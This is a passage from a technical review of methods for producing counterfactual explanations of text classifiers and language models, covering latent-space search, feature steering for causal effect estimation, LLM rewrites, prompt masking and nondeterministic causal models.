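An altered vector usually matches no real word. Pope and Fern therefore pass the altered vectors through the classifier's layers and then through an output layer that scores every word in the vocabulary at every position. They do this at each of 30 search steps and keep one new word per position, which gives 30 candidates for every word in the text.

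Trying every combination of replacements would take too long, because a text of 50 words has 1,500 possible single replacements and about 1.1 million possible pairs. The method narrows the search to the positions that most affect the classifier's score. It then tries random sets of replacements and estimates each replacement's Shapley value, which is roughly how much higher the classifier's score is when a set includes that replacement. A final search adds the best replacements one at a time until the classifier's answer changes or 15% of the text has been replaced.

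The table shows the results for RoBERTa on film reviews averaging 57 words. HotFlip, an earlier method, uses gradients to pick replacements and has no language model to suggest natural ones.

| Method | Answer not changed | Words or word pieces replaced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72 |
| Without the latent search | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63 |
| Without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 85 |
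| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |

The latent search flipped more answers but made the text less natural. Pope and Fern suggest that it can produce vectors unlike those the language model gets from real text, which is the off-manifold problem. The method did well even without the latent search, because it still tested combinations of real words on the real classifier. This testing mattered at least as much as the latent search.

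The edits also helped show what the classifiers relied on. Replacing one or two sentiment words often changed the prediction for a film review, even though the rest of the review still supported the original prediction. A second classifier, which judged whether a passage answers a question, seemed to rely heavily on words shared by the passage and the question. Some edits were less helpful, such as those that turned a sentiment phrase into a non-word. The method can only replace words, and it needs full access to a classifier built on a language model of this kind.

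### Steering texts to estimate causal effects

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to measure how a property of a text affects its readers. A researcher might measure, for example, how much insults lower people's agreement with a speaker. The measurement requires many texts that differ in that property and, ideally, in nothing else.

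They begin with labelled texts, such as public comments at Californian council meetings marked civil or uncivil. They find the sparse-autoencoder features whose values differ most between the two groups, and rank these by how consistently a linear classifier relies on them. They then read the features' labels and choose suitable ones by hand.

The steering formula is

h' = h + α‖h‖d,

where d is the feature's direction and ‖h‖ the length of the activation, so the push has the same relative size at every token. They used 25 strengths on 300 texts from each of three collections, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This gave 607,500 texts. A combined score for coherence and for how steadily the feature grew with α was highest at the middle layers in all three models.

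The steered texts are replies to the original texts, so they aren't minimal edits. In one example, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and Qwen2.5-7B answers as a council member while an "insults" feature is strengthened. At α = 0 the reply strongly supports the ban. At α = 0.2 it is still polite but argues against the ban, and at α = 0.5 it mocks the resident. If readers agree less with the last reply than with the first, the reason may be the change of position rather than the insults.

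The usual remedy is to compare texts that are alike in every other way, using an embedding to summarise each text. But an embedding also shows whether a text contains insults, so an insulting reply has no polite counterpart with the same embedding. Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from whether the feature is strong or weak in the text, and subtract the prediction. They prove that the remaining error in the estimated effect is at most

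2Lδ,

where δ is how much the other properties still differ between otherwise matched texts, and L is how sharply readers' responses depend on those properties.

To test the correction, they simulated readers' responses with a true average effect of 5. Controlling for the corrected embeddings gave much smaller errors than controlling for the full ones. However, they had computed the simulated responses from the corrected embeddings, which therefore contained exactly the information needed.

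Real readers could be harder to correct for. With only two groups, predicting a number from the group amounts to using the group's average. Suppose an insult lowers agreement by 1 point. Suppose also that the insulting replies are on average 0.6 points more opposed to the ban, and that each point of opposition lowers agreement by 2. The insulting replies then score

1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2

points lower. Subtracting the group averages gives both groups the same average position on the ban, so the controls no longer contain the difference that caused the extra 1.2 points. In the terms of the proof, δ is still large.

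Feldman and colleagues also measure the strength of a feature from the steered model's activations. If a restaurant-review classifier replaced the readers, the experiment would estimate the classifier's average response to what Qwen represents as an insult. That could be useful, but it wouldn't explain why a particular review got four stars.

### Asking a model to rewrite the text

You can also ask a language model for a version of the review that would get five stars. This needs no direction, steering strength or decoder. A 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues describes two common ways to improve the request. One puts examples of good edits in the prompt, and the other has the model name the words that carry the sentiment before it changes them. Asking a model is far cheaper than human editing, which in one project took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80 per text. In the survey's tests,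 quality fell quickly as texts got longer, and some rewrites were invalid, cut short or too condensed, but models have improved a great deal since then.

The request contains no information about the classifier, so the model will write what usually counts as a five-star review. Running the classifier on many rewrites and keeping those that get the intended label guarantees validity, but this tests only the changes the model happens to make.

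In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to explain their own answers by rewriting the input. Each model answered a question, rewrote the input so that its answer would become a given target, and then answered the rewritten version in a new conversation. The table shows how often two of the models reached the target and the edit distance of their successful rewrites, where 100% means that nothing of the original is left.

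| Task | Llama 3.3 70B: valid | Llama: edit distance | Gemma 2 27B: valid | Gemma: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 42% | 99% | 72% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 48% | 75% | 51% |
| Income from a personal description | 67% | 9% | 100% | 14% |
| Relation between two sentences | 87% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

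Gemma almost always reversed its own verdict on a film, but it replaced most of the review to do so. On math problems, the edits were tiny and usually wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

Gemma's success rate on the rewritten mathematics problems rose from 6% in a new conversation to 85% when its earlier messages were still in the context, presumably because it could copy the target number from them.

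Mathematics may be an unfair test, since it is hard to write a problem with a given solution. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it uses only a few simple properties, such as the size of a house or a person's age. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination, 1,600 in the case of houses, and so knew the nearest input that would change its answer. They then measured the excess distance,

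d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest valid edit),

on a scale where 1 is the full width of the dataset.

When asked only for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always produced an edit that changed its answer, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it was asked for the smallest change, the excess fell to 0.02 or less, but only about 40% of its edits changed the answer. Across all seven models and three tasks, asking for the smallest change raised the share of best possible edits from 3% to 15%.

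Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. The newest models in the experiment date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. A person with access to the model can also run it on a few edited inputs to get closer to the point where the answer changes, instead of relying on the model's predictions about itself.

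### Masking parts of a prompt

Goethals and colleagues apply this approach to language models that write open-ended text. They define a prompt-counterfactual explanation as a minimal set of parts of the prompt whose removal brings a score for the outputs below a chosen threshold. Removing only some of those parts would not be enough. The score can be the average sentiment of the outputs or the share that a classifier labels toxic, depending on what the user cares about.

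The algorithm replaces each word of the prompt in turn with underscores, has the model write several new outputs, and recomputes the score. If masking a single word changes the score enough, that word is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words. It can also split longer prompts into sentences instead of words.

GPT-2 wrote 100 stories for the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible" in the prompt, the average was positive, although many of the stories were still negative. If an explanation had required almost no negative stories, removing "horrible" would not have counted as one.

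In a larger test, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled the articles' political leaning. One headline was about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate. The classifier labelled eight of OLMo's ten articles for this headline right-leaning. Replacing "Trump" with underscores reduced this to none, and replacing "to" reduced it to one. Since "to" has no obvious political meaning, the underscores themselves may have caused the change, perhaps because a headline with a gap in it leads OLMo to write a different kind of text.

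The explanations helped predict which new headlines would lead OLMo to write right-leaning articles. Among 100 headlines rich in words that often appeared in the explanations, 49.8% of OLMo's articles were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the share to 31.4%. This is better evidence than most methods here provide, because it tests the explanations on texts that weren't used to find them. But it doesn't show whether the words affect the politics of what OLMo writes or just how the classifier judges it. If an article repeats a name from the headline, for example, the classifier may be reacting to the name.

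Rare behaviour is harder to explain because its count can fall by chance. For one prompt, 6 of OLMo's 100 outputs were toxic, and masking the words in an explanation had to bring the number below 5. If the true rate is 6%, masking a word that has no effect will pass this test 28% of the time. Masking the words reported for this prompt brought the number to 0 or 1, which is much less likely to be chance, but running the unchanged prompt several more times would be a useful control. The method also needs a new batch of outputs for every set of masked words, and it finds nothing if the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt.

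### Counterfactuals for a model that answers at random

Goethals and colleagues draw fresh outputs for every changed prompt. With fixed-noise counterfactuals, the model instead reuses the random draws behind the original output. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that fresh draws are the right general method. If a model produced output y from prompt x, the probability that it would have produced y* from another prompt x* is

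P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*).

To produce the counterfactual text, one runs the model on the new prompt and ignores the old output. Beckers treats each token as a truly random draw whose probabilities depend on the whole text before it. Changing the prompt changes the text that every draw depends on, so the earlier draws carry no information about the new ones.

On this view, reusing Gumbel noise adds a preference for outputs close to the original. Beckers considers this preference useful for some purposes but unhelpful for explanation, where the aim is to find a small change in the prompt that makes a large difference to the output. The preference makes such changes harder to find.

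That objection matters less for averages, such as the share of toxic outputs, because reusing the noise does not change them. For a single pair of texts, the bias toward similar texts can help by removing differences unrelated to the changed prompt, but the result then depends on the kind of noise one assumes.

Beckers also proposes, without testing it, a rule for selecting outputs that make good explanations. An output y' to the new prompt qualifies if

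d(y', y) / d(x*, x) ≥ ε and P(y' | x*) ≥ P(y | x),

where d measures distance and ε is greater than 1. If an edit changes 10% of the prompt and the output changes by 60%, the ratio is 6. The second condition excludes outputs that are less likely than the original one was.

Selecting outputs this way could exaggerate an edit's effect. Suppose 2% of the outputs to an edited prompt are very different from the original output and the rest are nearly the same. The rule keeps only the different ones, provided they are likely enough. Because any particular long text is very improbable, this condition may exclude few of them. A user would also need to know how often the model produces a qualifying output.

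### How the four routes compare

The four routes have different strengths. The experiments used different texts and measures, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Route | Valid | Minimal | Plausible | Relevant to the explained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the classifier's latent space | 95–97% in Pope and Fern's tests | About 3% of the text replaced | Mostly, with some odd words | Yes, its gradients and scores guide the search |
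| Steering a language model | Needs checking for each text | Rarely, much of the text may change | At moderate strengths | Only if both models use the concept |
| Asking for a rewrite | Varies greatly by task | Often conflicts with validity | Usually fluent | Only after testing many versions |
| Masking parts of a prompt | Yes, apart from sampling error | Yes, for the chosen units | No, the prompt has gaps | Yes, but the output classifier also affects the result |

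Editing the text directly avoids much of the trouble with latent spaces. It doesn't require choosing a steering strength or decoding a shifted vector, and it leaves the words outside the edit unchanged. When the explained model is a classifier, direct editing also removes most of the sampling noise, because the classifier gives the same text the same rating every time.

Explaining a decision by changing parts of a text requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a part and how to replace it. Replacing words one by one works well when single words express the property, as "rude" and "friendly" do. It works less well for sarcasm, or for a review that is polite throughout but becomes colder towards the end, because no single word expresses the property. A language model can change such a property by rewriting the text, but only if the person asking for the rewrite has thought of the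 property or the model happens to vary it.

### Cues that nobody thought to name

The best argument for latent methods is that they can find features that few people would think of asking a model to change in a rewrite. Feldman and colleagues didn't need to know what makes a comment uncivil before they searched for features that distinguish civil comments from uncivil ones. One could do the same with a restaurant classifier by comparing the reviews it rates four stars with those it rates five. The five-star reviews might more often mention a birthday, or read as if a tourist wrote them.

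Methods that work on words can also produce surprising findings. Pope and Fern, for example, noticed that a classifier relied on shared words. A feature can cover something broader, such as a tone or a type of writer, that each review expresses in different words.

A search like this can only reveal features that the researchers keep. Feldman and colleagues excluded features whose labels mentioned punctuation or formatting, then hand-picked the ones that matched their topic. Those are sensible choices for studying political speech, but they would hide a classifier's tendency to score text higher for exclamation marks. The classifier may also use a cue that the autoencoder never learned, because the features come from a language model's activations.

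Any difference the latent space suggests between the two groups of reviews is also only a correlation, but it can be tested by editing reviews directly. For example, reviews that mention birthdays may get five stars because people choose good restaurants for their birthdays. To check whether the mention itself affects the classifier, one can add a birthday to several four-star reviews, change nothing else, and run the classifier on both versions.
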